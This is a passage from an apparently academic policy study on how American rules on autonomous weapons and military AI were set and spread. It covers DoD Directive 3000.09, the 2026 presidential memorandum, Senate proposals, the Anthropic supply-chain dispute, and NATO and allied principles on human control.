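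Semi-autonomous weapons skip this senior review, provided they have no autonomous mode. Under the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), so do three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire at equipment and never at people;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at equipment;
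- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment, such as jammers.

Mines, cyber weapons and unarmed drones fall outside the directive altogether.

Take a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for one model of tank and attacks the first it finds.

1. *Classification.* An operator has chosen a type of tank, and under the directive a particular model of tank is a class of targets, not a specific group. The drone is autonomous.
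2. *Exemptions.* It hunts and does not defend, so none applies.
3. *Approval to develop.* The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check seven points. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The drone must finish within the time and area they intended, or else stop or ask an operator. The officials also look at the risk to things that are not targets, protection against failure and tampering, the plans for testing, consistency with the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.
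4. *Testing.* Engineers verify the software and try the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Because it uses AI, they also confirm that they can reprogram it quickly on new data.
5. *Approval to field.* The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the three officials go through another seven points. They now want results in place of plans, including trained operators, a finished legal review, and a scheme for spotting changes in the environment that could make the drone fail.
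6. *Changes.* If engineers later retrain the drone to hunt missile launchers as well, the new target set probably takes it outside the original approval, and it goes back to step 3.

This drone would need senior review even if an operator locked it onto one tank before launch, because it would still have its hunting mode. A version that could attack only a tank an operator had already selected would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

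The procedure is demanding on paper, but outsiders know almost nothing about its use. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review in the directive's first seven years. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official declined to discuss individual weapons, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) a similar answer that September. The prospect of review may have deterred proposals, nobody may have proposed a weapon that needed it, or reviews may have taken place in secret. The public evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, so it can't show whether the directive restrains anything.

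### No one has to approve each attack

The tank-hunting drone could pass every step without anybody approving the particular tank it destroys, because the directive has never required a human in the loop. Carter (2022), in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, pointed out that the directive he had signed does not use the phrase "man in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a requirement that doesn't exist. Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military innovation appeared earlier, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision.

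The mistake persists inside the Pentagon. In June 2026 a defence official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This may be true of American practice, but it is false of the directive, whose review process exists to approve weapons that work without a human in the loop.

The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no minimum, and the 2023 glossary, which defines seventeen terms, including "operator", doesn't define it. The vagueness has some justification, because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has less time to decide than a planning staff. But it also means that nobody outside the approval process can show that a weapon breaks the rule. Less well-known clauses set firmer limits, such as the requirement on time and area, which Scharre reads as ruling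 out any autonomous weapon that is unbounded in either.

This complicates the study of diffusion. A government that adopts a human-in-the-loop rule because it believes the United States has one ends up with a stricter policy than the American one. Copying the American wording accurately does not commit a government to a review process unless it copies that process too.

### What changed in 2023

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Horowitz had told a conference the previous May that a decade of advances in AI made it a good time for another look (Air Force Times, 2022). The original directive's expiry date probably mattered less than it first appears. The directive was due to expire on 21 November 2022 unless renewed or recertified (Department of Defense, 2012), but a 2017 reprint, otherwise administrative, removed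 that clause.

Officials played down the revision, with one calling it "a clarification, not a major change" in the Department of Defense's own account. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reviewed the text line by line and largely agreed, noting that the central phrase and the core definition of an autonomous weapon were unchanged. Some of the smaller changes he found tighten the policy, and others loosen it.

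| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area, with room for other limits | Tighter |
| Risk to things that are not targets | No separate check | Reviewers must verify that the design accounts for it | Tighter |
| Modified weapons | No guidance on re-approval | New review if algorithms, targets or setting change substantially | Tighter |
| Exempt weapons | No record required | Officials must document why no review is needed | Tighter |
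| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
| Supervised defence of bases | Weapon sits with the people it protects | Weapon may be elsewhere on a network | Looser |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vessels | Senior review | Exempt | Looser |
| Urgent waiver | Three officials request it | Any one of them may | Looser |

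Two sentences in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) have no counterpart in the new text. One is the rule, discussed earlier, that semi-autonomous drones must be designed not to pick new targets when jammed. Much of its effect survives through the definitions, because a drone designed to pick new targets when jammed now counts as autonomous and needs senior review. Still, such a design is now subject to approval instead of a flat ban. The other sentence said that the legal review could not be waived, even in urgent cases. Its omission is probably less serious than it looks, because a separate directive still requires lawyers to review every weapon, and the department has done such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974.

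Human Rights Watch judged that the new directive revised the old policy without radically changing it. Advocates of robotic weapons told Breaking Defense that it was good news for them, because it made the route to approval clear, with a flowchart and a new advisory working group, and added no major limits. Both views seem right. In 2024, a programme manager with an autonomous weapon to propose had an obvious office to send it to, unlike in 2022.

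### Orders to move faster

The second Trump administration, which calls the Pentagon the Department of War, has kept the directive while pushing hard for faster adoption of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force, and he told officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in contracts for AI services.

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gives Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and orders a review every year after that. In it, Trump complained that earlier administrations had burdened AI with bureaucracy while competitors fielded autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and defines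 controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is a general standard for supervising machines, and it does not specify how much judgement a person must exercise before a weapon fires.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No updated directive had appeared in public by early December, and *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 text as in force on 23 September. Wood and Hamilton explain that the review is under strain because armies want to retrain targeting models on fresh battlefield data, and properly testing one version can take longer than the company needs to build the next. They doubt that cutting rules would solve this, because small changes in training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside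 development.

Horowitz told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the armed forces to insist on weapons that work. This is a reasonable point about accidents, since commanders don't want weapons that hit their own side. It is less reassuring about civilians, because even a perfectly reliable weapon can kill them if someone gives it a bad target profile.

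### The Senate's attempt to spell out the phrase

The next defence secretary could drop the directive, which is one reason some senators want a statute. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the 2023 review process into law. Democrats drafted most of this language and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

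The committee would also say more about what human judgement involves. Weapons would have to let an operator supervise them, provide a way to intervene or stop them, include fail-safes that permit manual control, send operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. A register would track failures and near misses, and AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

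NOTUS reported that the bill falls short of detailing what human judgement would look like, while the Arms Control Association saw the list as elaborating on that judgement. They differ mostly in what they expect from a definition. The list describes the equipment a person needs to exercise judgement, but leaves open how recent or specific the judgement must be. It could still rule out some weapons. If a drone is designed to keep searching for targets after jamming cuts its radio link, no operator can supervise it or call it off once the link is lost. A strict reader might conclude that the bill forbids such a drone, while a lenient one would say that the design allowed supervision and the enemy prevented it.

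The committee would also put the Pentagon's independent testing office in charge of making sure that these weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If both went through, the rule would quite possibly be weaker in practice despite being stronger in law.

### Who may set the limits: the Anthropic case

Until 2026 the argument over limits on American military AI involved the Pentagon, Congress and campaigners. That year Anthropic, which supplied the military with its Claude AI models, asked for assurances that they would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restriction and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of its contracts.

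In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

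The court rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier. They do not change how much autonomy a weapon may have, but they still affect that question considerably in practice. Anthropic wanted a stricter rule than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons once they pass review. If a company can lose its government business by insisting on such a rule, few others will insist on one.

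Memorandum 11 points the same way. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can be granted waivers of up to a year. There is a decent argument for these rules. Soldiers can't rely on software that a vendor might switch off during a war, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. The argument is strongest where the government's own limits are clear, but here the main limit is a phrase the Pentagon has not defined, in a directive the president has told it to rewrite.

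### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran showed that AI can play a large part in attacks that involve no autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS, systems such as Claude can sift large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, American forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date.

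A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show that people had too little time to consider each one. Fifty teams working in parallel would each have had 72 minutes per attack, and staffs may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. The Pentagon has not published how long people spent on each target or how often they rejected one, which would settle the question. The reports also don't establish that AI picked the school. Outdated records can mislead a human analyst just as easily, though a faster system will carry the same error into more strikes before anyone catches it.

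The directive covers little of this. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which seems to exclude software that recommends targets to a human planner. A missile fired at coordinates that a person has approved is at most semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review either, however the coordinates were generated. For the same reason, the reported use would not have violated the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had requested. The Pentagon holds that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. How much that responsibility means depends on whether the operator had the time and information to reject the software's recommendation.

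### What the United States buys

American spending on autonomy has grown quickly under both parties. In August 2023, seven months after she signed the revised directive, Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in numbers. It received roughly $500 million for fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon requested about the same for 2025. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme posed immense technological and personnel challenges. By the August 2025 deadline the armed forces had reportedly received hundreds of systems, and the work passed to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

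The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 gave autonomy its own heading for the first time, at $13.4 billion, of which $9.4 billion was for aircraft. This total can't be compared directly with Replicator's $500 million because it includes many programmes that already existed under other headings. It also covers remotely piloted aircraft, support drones and software as well as weapons that select their own targets. Budget documents don't sort purchases by the directive's categories, so they don't show how much the United States spends on autonomous weapons.

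In the summer of 2026 Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. According to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo's signatories wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if legislation does not arrive. The Senate committee had proposed its own robotics command in June, so the dispute is likely to be over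 the command's powers more than its existence.

### What drove the policy

Four explanations for the directive are in circulation, and the dates rule some of them out for some years.

Campaigners almost certainly did not cause the 2012 directive. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the report that brought the issue to wide attention, on 19 November 2012. Carter signed the directive two days later, too soon for a Pentagon working group to have written it in response. Stop Killer Robots started the following spring. A few academics had been calling for arms control on robots since 2009, so some indirect influence is possible. Campaigners had a decade to influence the 2023 revision, but it left the phrase they most disliked unchanged.

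Fear of accidents is the motive best supported by the documents. The 2012 directive lists preventing failures and unintended engagements as one of its two purposes, and most of its detailed requirements concern testing, tamper-proofing and training. Stated purposes can be cosmetic, but these requirements take money and time to meet, so they are better evidence of motive than a preamble.

A wish to permit development is hard to separate from that fear, because the same rules serve both. Approval procedures tell engineers what they must do to get a weapon accepted, and neither version of the directive bans any type of autonomous weapon. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objected in 2023 that the policy could facilitate these weapons instead of controlling them. Scharre inferred from the many procedural additions that people inside the department had been asking how to use the process.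 In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), Horowitz said one aim was a common understanding of what the directive says. Permitting development looks like the main motive in 2023. The motive in 2012 is less clear, since a policy meant chiefly to get weapons approved would probably not have gone seven years without a known review.

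Rivalry with China is the explanation with the most developed theory. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, trace American policy on autonomous weapons from the 1990s and argue that governments increase their control over private innovators when geopolitical competition is strong. They discuss Directive 3000.09 under a phase of centralised capacity-building in the mid-to-late 2010s, driven by fear of China. But Carter signed the directive in 2012, during their previous phase, when they describe competition as still moderate. The United States outspent China on defence by about seven to one in 2010, and the ratio fell to 3.7 only in 2015. Their argument fits Replicator much better than it fits the directive.

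The theory also fits 2026, though by "control" it means the state's control over companies, not a soldier's control over a weapon. It predicts that when both technology and rivalry are moving fast, governments will rely heavily on private firms while binding them with strict rules. Memorandum 11 closely matches this prediction, and it binds the firms while ordering the armed forces to remove barriers to their own use of AI.

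Of the mechanisms that spread policies between states, only competition explains much of the US case. The 2012 policy looks like an independent choice by a country worried about its own weapons. By 2026 the president was citing competitors' actions to justify a rewrite, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was telling NOTUS that any policy has to take account of what adversaries will bring to the battlefield. The memorandum contains no evidence about how rivals supervise their weapons, but competition can loosen rules even when it rests only on a belief about rivals. So far, the loosening has come through orders and organisational changes. The rules on autonomous weapons are still those of 2023, and the overdue update will show whether competition has changed them.

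## NATO allies: shared principles and pressure from the strongest member

NATO is the most likely place for American doctrine to have spread. Its members train with American forces, buy American weapons and depend on American protection, and since 2021 they have shared a set of principles for military AI that closely resembles the Pentagon's. Comparing the texts phrase by phrase shows how much the allies copied. Their reasons are harder to establish, but Washington has not promoted such principles abroad since 2025. That change gives a rough test of whether the allies held them only to please Washington.

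### What NATO took from the Pentagon

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for using AI in and out of combat. Its AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had spent 15 months developing the principles, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

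The Pentagon edited the Defense Innovation Board's draft AI ethics principles before adopting them. ANSI's *Defense Innovation Board Report on AI Features Ethics Principles, Recommendations* (2019) gives the Board's wording, which held humans responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems. The Pentagon removed "outcomes". It also promised only to "minimize" unintended bias that would harm people, while the Board wanted deliberate steps to "avoid" it. Removing "outcomes" matters more, because an officer could follow every procedure for using a weapon and still not be responsible for what it hit.

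NATO's defence ministers endorsed six principles of their own in October 2021, and Britain published five more in June 2022.

| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Britain, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | AI must comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law | An existing duty, kept outside the five principles |
| Responsibility | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay responsible for use | Same phrase, but nobody is named as exercising the judgment; "clear human responsibility" | Humans answer for outcomes, through defined means of human control |
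| Understanding | Relevant personnel understand the technology; methods are auditable | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Relevant people understand systems and outputs; designers must provide for this |
| Reliability | Defined uses, tested throughout a system's life | Almost the same words, plus certification | Systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" |
| Switching off | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Almost the same words, plus "appropriate human-machine interaction" | No principle |
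| Bias | Deliberate steps to minimise it | Proactive steps to minimise it | Mitigate bias and other unintended harms |
| Effects on people | No principle | No principle | Assess effects on everyone involved, including targets |

The American and NATO texts share nine consecutive words on reliability ("will be subject to testing and assurance within those") and eight on governability ("the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences"). Thirty governments with similar laws and worries would not have arrived at both phrases independently. NATO describes its principles as based on "Allied approaches" and on work in international forums, and notes that some allies already had national principles. That description is accurate but understates how much came from the United States.

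NATO's drafters also changed the Pentagon's wording. In the Pentagon's sentence on responsibility, the department's personnel exercise judgment, while NATO's version states only that AI applications will be developed and used with judgment, without specifying whose. The drafters dropped the word "auditable" and added a principle of lawfulness, a role for NATO or national certification, and "human-machine interaction", a term from the guiding principles that the Geneva talks produced in 2019.

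Neither text contains the phrase "human control". The allies have jointly committed to judgment and human responsibility, and only individual members have adopted stricter language. Later NATO documents have not narrowed this gap. The Autonomy Implementation Plan, which NATO (2022) summarises, extends the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI and commits NATO to following the Geneva guiding principles, but sets no level of human involvement. When the allies revised their AI strategy in July 2024, they released only a summary with few details that day, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The summary lists the six principles by name and adds goals for testing, skills and interoperability. It identifies accountability when humans and machines work together as an issue needing attention, but proposes no rule.

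### Britain's principles and a stricter phrase

Britain's five principles owe much less to American wording. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) describes more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts, run jointly with a government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The work must therefore have begun by the end of 2020, before NATO had any principles. The British text restores the responsibility for outcomes that the Pentagon had cut. Under its first principle, human-centricity, which has no American counterpart, officials should consider a system's effects even on the people it targets. But the text has no principle on switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

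Foreign ideas could reach the ministry through its ethics panel. Its members included Merel Ekelhof, then an exchange officer at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who attended in a personal capacity. Richard Moyes also sat on the panel. He was from Article 36, the campaign group usually credited with coining "meaningful human control". The panel advised on the principles but played no part in the policy on autonomous weapons, so its membership is weak evidence that either the Pentagon or campaigners influenced that policy.

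In the 2022 paper, the ministry states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. This commitment rules out only weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and the ministry accepts that setting a weapon's operating parameters beforehand can be enough involvement. Its example is a system that defends a ship against hypersonic missiles by opening fire faster than a person could react, which is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition.

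In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into a rule book, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It grounds British policy in "meaningful human control", which people exercise through context-appropriate involvement. British officials adopted the campaigners' phrase, which American diplomats resist, but kept the standard flexible enough for the ship's defences to meet it.

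The rule book's binding requirements matter more than the phrase. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. Teams must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI after allowing for safeguards. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, and lower ones stay with the service or organisation concerned. The rule book also partly fixes the 2022 omission by requiring commanders to withdraw any system in use that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

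The American directive refers weapons to senior officials if they select their own targets. The British rules refer any risky system to more senior officials, whether or not it is a weapon. They expressly include software that recognises objects in surveillance images or proposes courses of action, so they cover the kind of targeting software that the American directive seems to leave out.

It is less clear whether the British rules restrain anyone. The ministry's covering note calls the rule book an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist, and it allows teams that can't comply to assess the extra risk and carry on. The data ethics centre, CDEI, had warned in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) that principles and policy alone would not ensure ethical outcomes. The web page for the UK Ministry of Defence's progress report,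 *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes the work as the start of a journey. The British rules go further than NATO's principles, but they are only in their second year and are little evidence of what happens in the field.

### What other allies refuse, and what they allow

France, Germany and the Netherlands all reject some autonomous weapons, and each began doing so before the Pentagon adopted its five AI principles. In April 2019 the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, set out three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and a command that always remains responsible. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2018 and again in 2021 to reject autonomous weapons outside human control and to seek to outlaw them internationally. In 2015 two Dutch advisory bodies recommended meaningful human control, and the government accepted the idea.

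The French position depends on a distinction between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. In 2021, the armed forces ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons, which it described as able to change their own rules for engaging targets beyond the framework set by their users, and to act without any assessment of the situation by the command. The committee thought France could, under certain conditions, develop partially autonomous weapons, which may identify, classify and attack targets by themselves within limits set by a human commander.

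The Pentagon would send the tank-hunting drone from the American case to senior review. France would probably call it partially autonomous, because a commander fixed the target, area and time. Britain could count setting those parameters as human involvement. Germany rejects weapons wholly outside human control, but its diplomats expect most control to come before target selection, so it wouldn't reject this drone on that ground. The Dutch advisers placed meaningful control largely in the human decision to deploy the weapon, so the drone might also meet their standard if the commander knew enough about the area.

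The allied governments that most strongly reject autonomous weapons define what they reject quite narrowly. They rule out weapons that can rewrite their own limits, which few generals would want anyway. Unlike Washington, though, they were willing to put their refusal into international rules. In July 2022 France, Germany and the Netherlands joined Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

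Belgium goes further. In 2018 its Chamber of Representatives passed a resolution asking the government to work for an international ban and to keep such weapons out of the Belgian armed forces, and Belgium supports a binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Belgium has evidently remained a NATO member in good standing, which counts against the idea that the alliance forces members to drop such positions, though it may still apply gentler pressure. A small army also gives up less by promising restraint than the French or British armies would.

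### How pressure could work

Interoperability, the ability of allied forces to fight with each other's equipment and data, is the most obvious channel for convergence. NATO gave it as a purpose of the six principles, and the British rule book repeats the argument that responsible AI processes give allies more assurance about each other's systems. British officials also borrowed NATO's language when they called for an approach "in accordance with our values, norms and international law". That phrase is in the covering note, though, and the rules themselves are worded differently.

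Since 2024 NATO has also wanted allies to make measurable commitments to integrate AI through its Defence Planning Process, in which they agree what forces each will supply. That process gives the alliance some leverage over national budgets. The published goals cover AI adoption and compatibility, not how much control a person keeps over an attack, so they could lead an ally to buy AI faster without changing its position on human judgment.

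The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was supposed to put the principles into practice. Defence ministers approved it in October 2022, with one nominee from each member state, and asked it to write a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard, but member states could use the board's tools "on a voluntary basis" (NATO, 2022). The board first met in February 2023 to begin work on the standard. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, lists that meeting but no finished standard. The standard puts little pressure on member states because it is optional for them and may not yet exist.

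The Pentagon gained a more direct channel to its partners in September 2020, when its Joint AI Center launched the AI Partnership for Defense. Seven of the thirteen founding countries were then in NATO: the United States, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France and Norway. The others were Australia, Finland, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, and Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in 2021. Officials met to compare how they put ethical principles into practice and to make cooperation easier, but the partnership imposed no obligations. It began seven months after the Pentagon adopted its principles and thirteen months before NATO adopted similar ones, so it could have helped spread the American text. The timing is consistent with American pressure, but it fits equally well with persuasion or with allies' familiarity with the only finished text available.

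Dependence on American suppliers could matter more than any of these forums. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, describes the United States as offering the most advanced defence technology at the expense of sovereignty, and argues that Britain can build its own capabilities without giving up the alliance. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch". A government that depends on American technology has an obvious reason not to annoy Washington. But this dependence gives Washington no reason to demand promises of human control, and its priorities have lately been different.

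### After Washington changed course

The Trump administration's change in policy helps test why allies spoke of responsible AI and human control. If they did so mainly because Washington wanted them to, their language should weaken once Washington no longer wants that, but it should hold if they had come to support these principles themselves.

American policy abroad did change. In *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) contrast the Biden administration's sponsorship of an international declaration on military AI with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In that plan, the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulation, and said it wanted allies to use American AI and adopt American export controls. In February 2026 the United States declined to sign the final document of the third summit on Responsible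 AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and in June President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

The change is incomplete, though. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" remains in the directive, and Washington has not visibly asked allies to drop their own commitments. The Pentagon's web page on its five principles now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be outdated, but the notice includes no statement that the Pentagon has withdrawn the principles.

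NATO's web page of November 2026 still lists all six of its AI principles as current policy, including governability and human responsibility. The measures allied leaders have added since 2025 don't contradict these principles, but nearly all of them focus on speed and volume. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, endorsed at The Hague in June 2025, aims to bring new technology into national forces within 24 months and encourages governments to accept more risk. At Ankara in July 2026, leaders agreed a package to expand production and a counter-drone initiative worth over $40 billion.

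Britain's position is more mixed. At Geneva in May 2025 its diplomats backed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" against American opposition, and the Ministry of Defence continued to report its progress in applying the ethical principles. In June 2026, however, the defence secretary and the ministry's senior leaders wrote to all staff that Britain had to adopt and exploit AI faster than its adversaries. Their letter, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), promises swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems, asks staff to be bold, and refers to applying AI "responsibly and ethically", but doesn't mention human control. A junior minister's answer in October, printed in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), stresses safe, legal and ethical use and cooperation with NATO on responsible AI, but also leaves out human control.

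Silence in a staff letter is weak evidence of a policy change. The letter appeared five days after Trump's order to rewrite the directive, probably too soon to be a reply to it. It gives Ukraine's experience and the danger of falling behind adversaries as reasons for haste, which points to learning and competition more than to American pressure. But the letter also includes commitments to work with the US government on access to the most advanced American models and to match the procurement approach of partners and allies, so dependence on the US may have played some part.

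British targeting plans still include people. The parliamentary research office POST describes a Ministry of Defence scenario for its planned digital targeting web, a network that links sensors to weapons, in which human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm a threat from approaching drones. It is unclear how much the deciders could do in a real attack. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry will struggle to learn whether its deciders are preventing mistakes.

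The ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. Its leaders have also promised a new strategic approach to AI and further work on the legal and ethical framework. If the new rules drop "meaningful human control" and the approval levels, that will establish that the commitment has weakened, which a phrase missing from a letter can't do.

France has spent these years building its own AI industry. Grantland and colleagues describe a defence AI agency created in 2024, plans to invest €2 billion by 2030, and a framework agreement with the French company Mistral to supply models and software. They also note that unclear standards for auditing, testing and oversight could leave France relying too heavily on AI advice. French ministers had stressed human control since 2019 and wanted independence from American suppliers, so France had little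 reason to change its wording on human control when Washington did.

For Germany and the Netherlands, the evidence is mostly diplomatic. Germany, like Britain, backed the Dutch ambassador's compromise phrase in Geneva, and the Dutch government helped convene the 2025 consultations before the REAIM summit. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain all signed the summit's document in February 2026 without the United States. Diplomatic statements are weaker evidence than a rule book of what soldiers may do. Still, four of the closest American allies publicly endorsed responsible military AI when doing so won them no favor with the US government.

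That result makes it hard to believe the version of the pressure theory in which allies say what Washington wants and stop when it loses interest. It is weaker evidence against a softer version, because Washington's shift is under two years old, leaving an old principle on a web page takes no effort, and NATO's emphasis has moved towards speed at the same time as America's. An ally can keep the wording of a commitment and still spend its money and attention elsewhere. Procurement evidence is needed to show whether European purchases have followed.

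### Would the allies have written much the same anyway?

NATO's members might well have adopted similar principles without pressure or coordination, because most are democracies with similar legal duties and voters who dislike the idea of machines deciding to kill. The British defence ministry gave the loss of public consent as one of its reasons for taking the risks of AI seriously.

An American alliance isn't needed to explain agreement on international law and risk reduction, since the consultations in which Afina saw that agreement included Seoul, Islamabad and Nairobi. The French, German, Dutch and Belgian commitments to human control all predate the Pentagon's 2020 principles. They came after its 2012 directive, but they use the language of control, which the directive avoids.

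Shared law explains more of the similarity between allies' principles than similar public opinion does, but neither accounts for the passages NATO copied from the Pentagon's list. Public opinion did not predict countries' positions in Soni's study, and voters are unlikely to care whether a system has "explicit, well-defined" uses. Shared law best explains the lawfulness principle, which NATO added and the Pentagon's list didn't have. The copied passages are about testing, defined uses and switching systems off, where the law of armed conflict leaves drafters a great deal of freedom.

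European governments probably reached their views on human control largely by themselves, for legal and domestic political reasons, and those views have held since 2025. When NATO later needed common principles for AI in general, its members probably took much of the text from the United States, which had already written its own, because that text was available and acceptable and they all expected to work with American systems. This diffusion looks more like borrowing a draft than yielding to a demand, though soft coercion, as Simmons and her colleagues describe it, may still have made the American draft the natural choice.

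The evidence doesn't distinguish between those last two motives, partly because all thirty allies endorsed the text together. The next revision of NATO's strategy may be more informative. NATO decides by consensus, so an American government that disliked the principles could refuse to renew them, and its allies would then have to either give up the wording or defend it. The United States has no such veto over the British rule book or the French distinction.

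## Voluntary declarations: who signed, and who stopped signing

In 2023 the United States tried to spread its principles for military AI well beyond NATO by drafting the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration lists practices that any government could endorse without legal obligation. Separately, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse.

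These texts come closest to showing the adoption of human-control commitments over time. They are dated, some have official lists of signatories, and a powerful backer later lost interest in them.

### How the American draft changed

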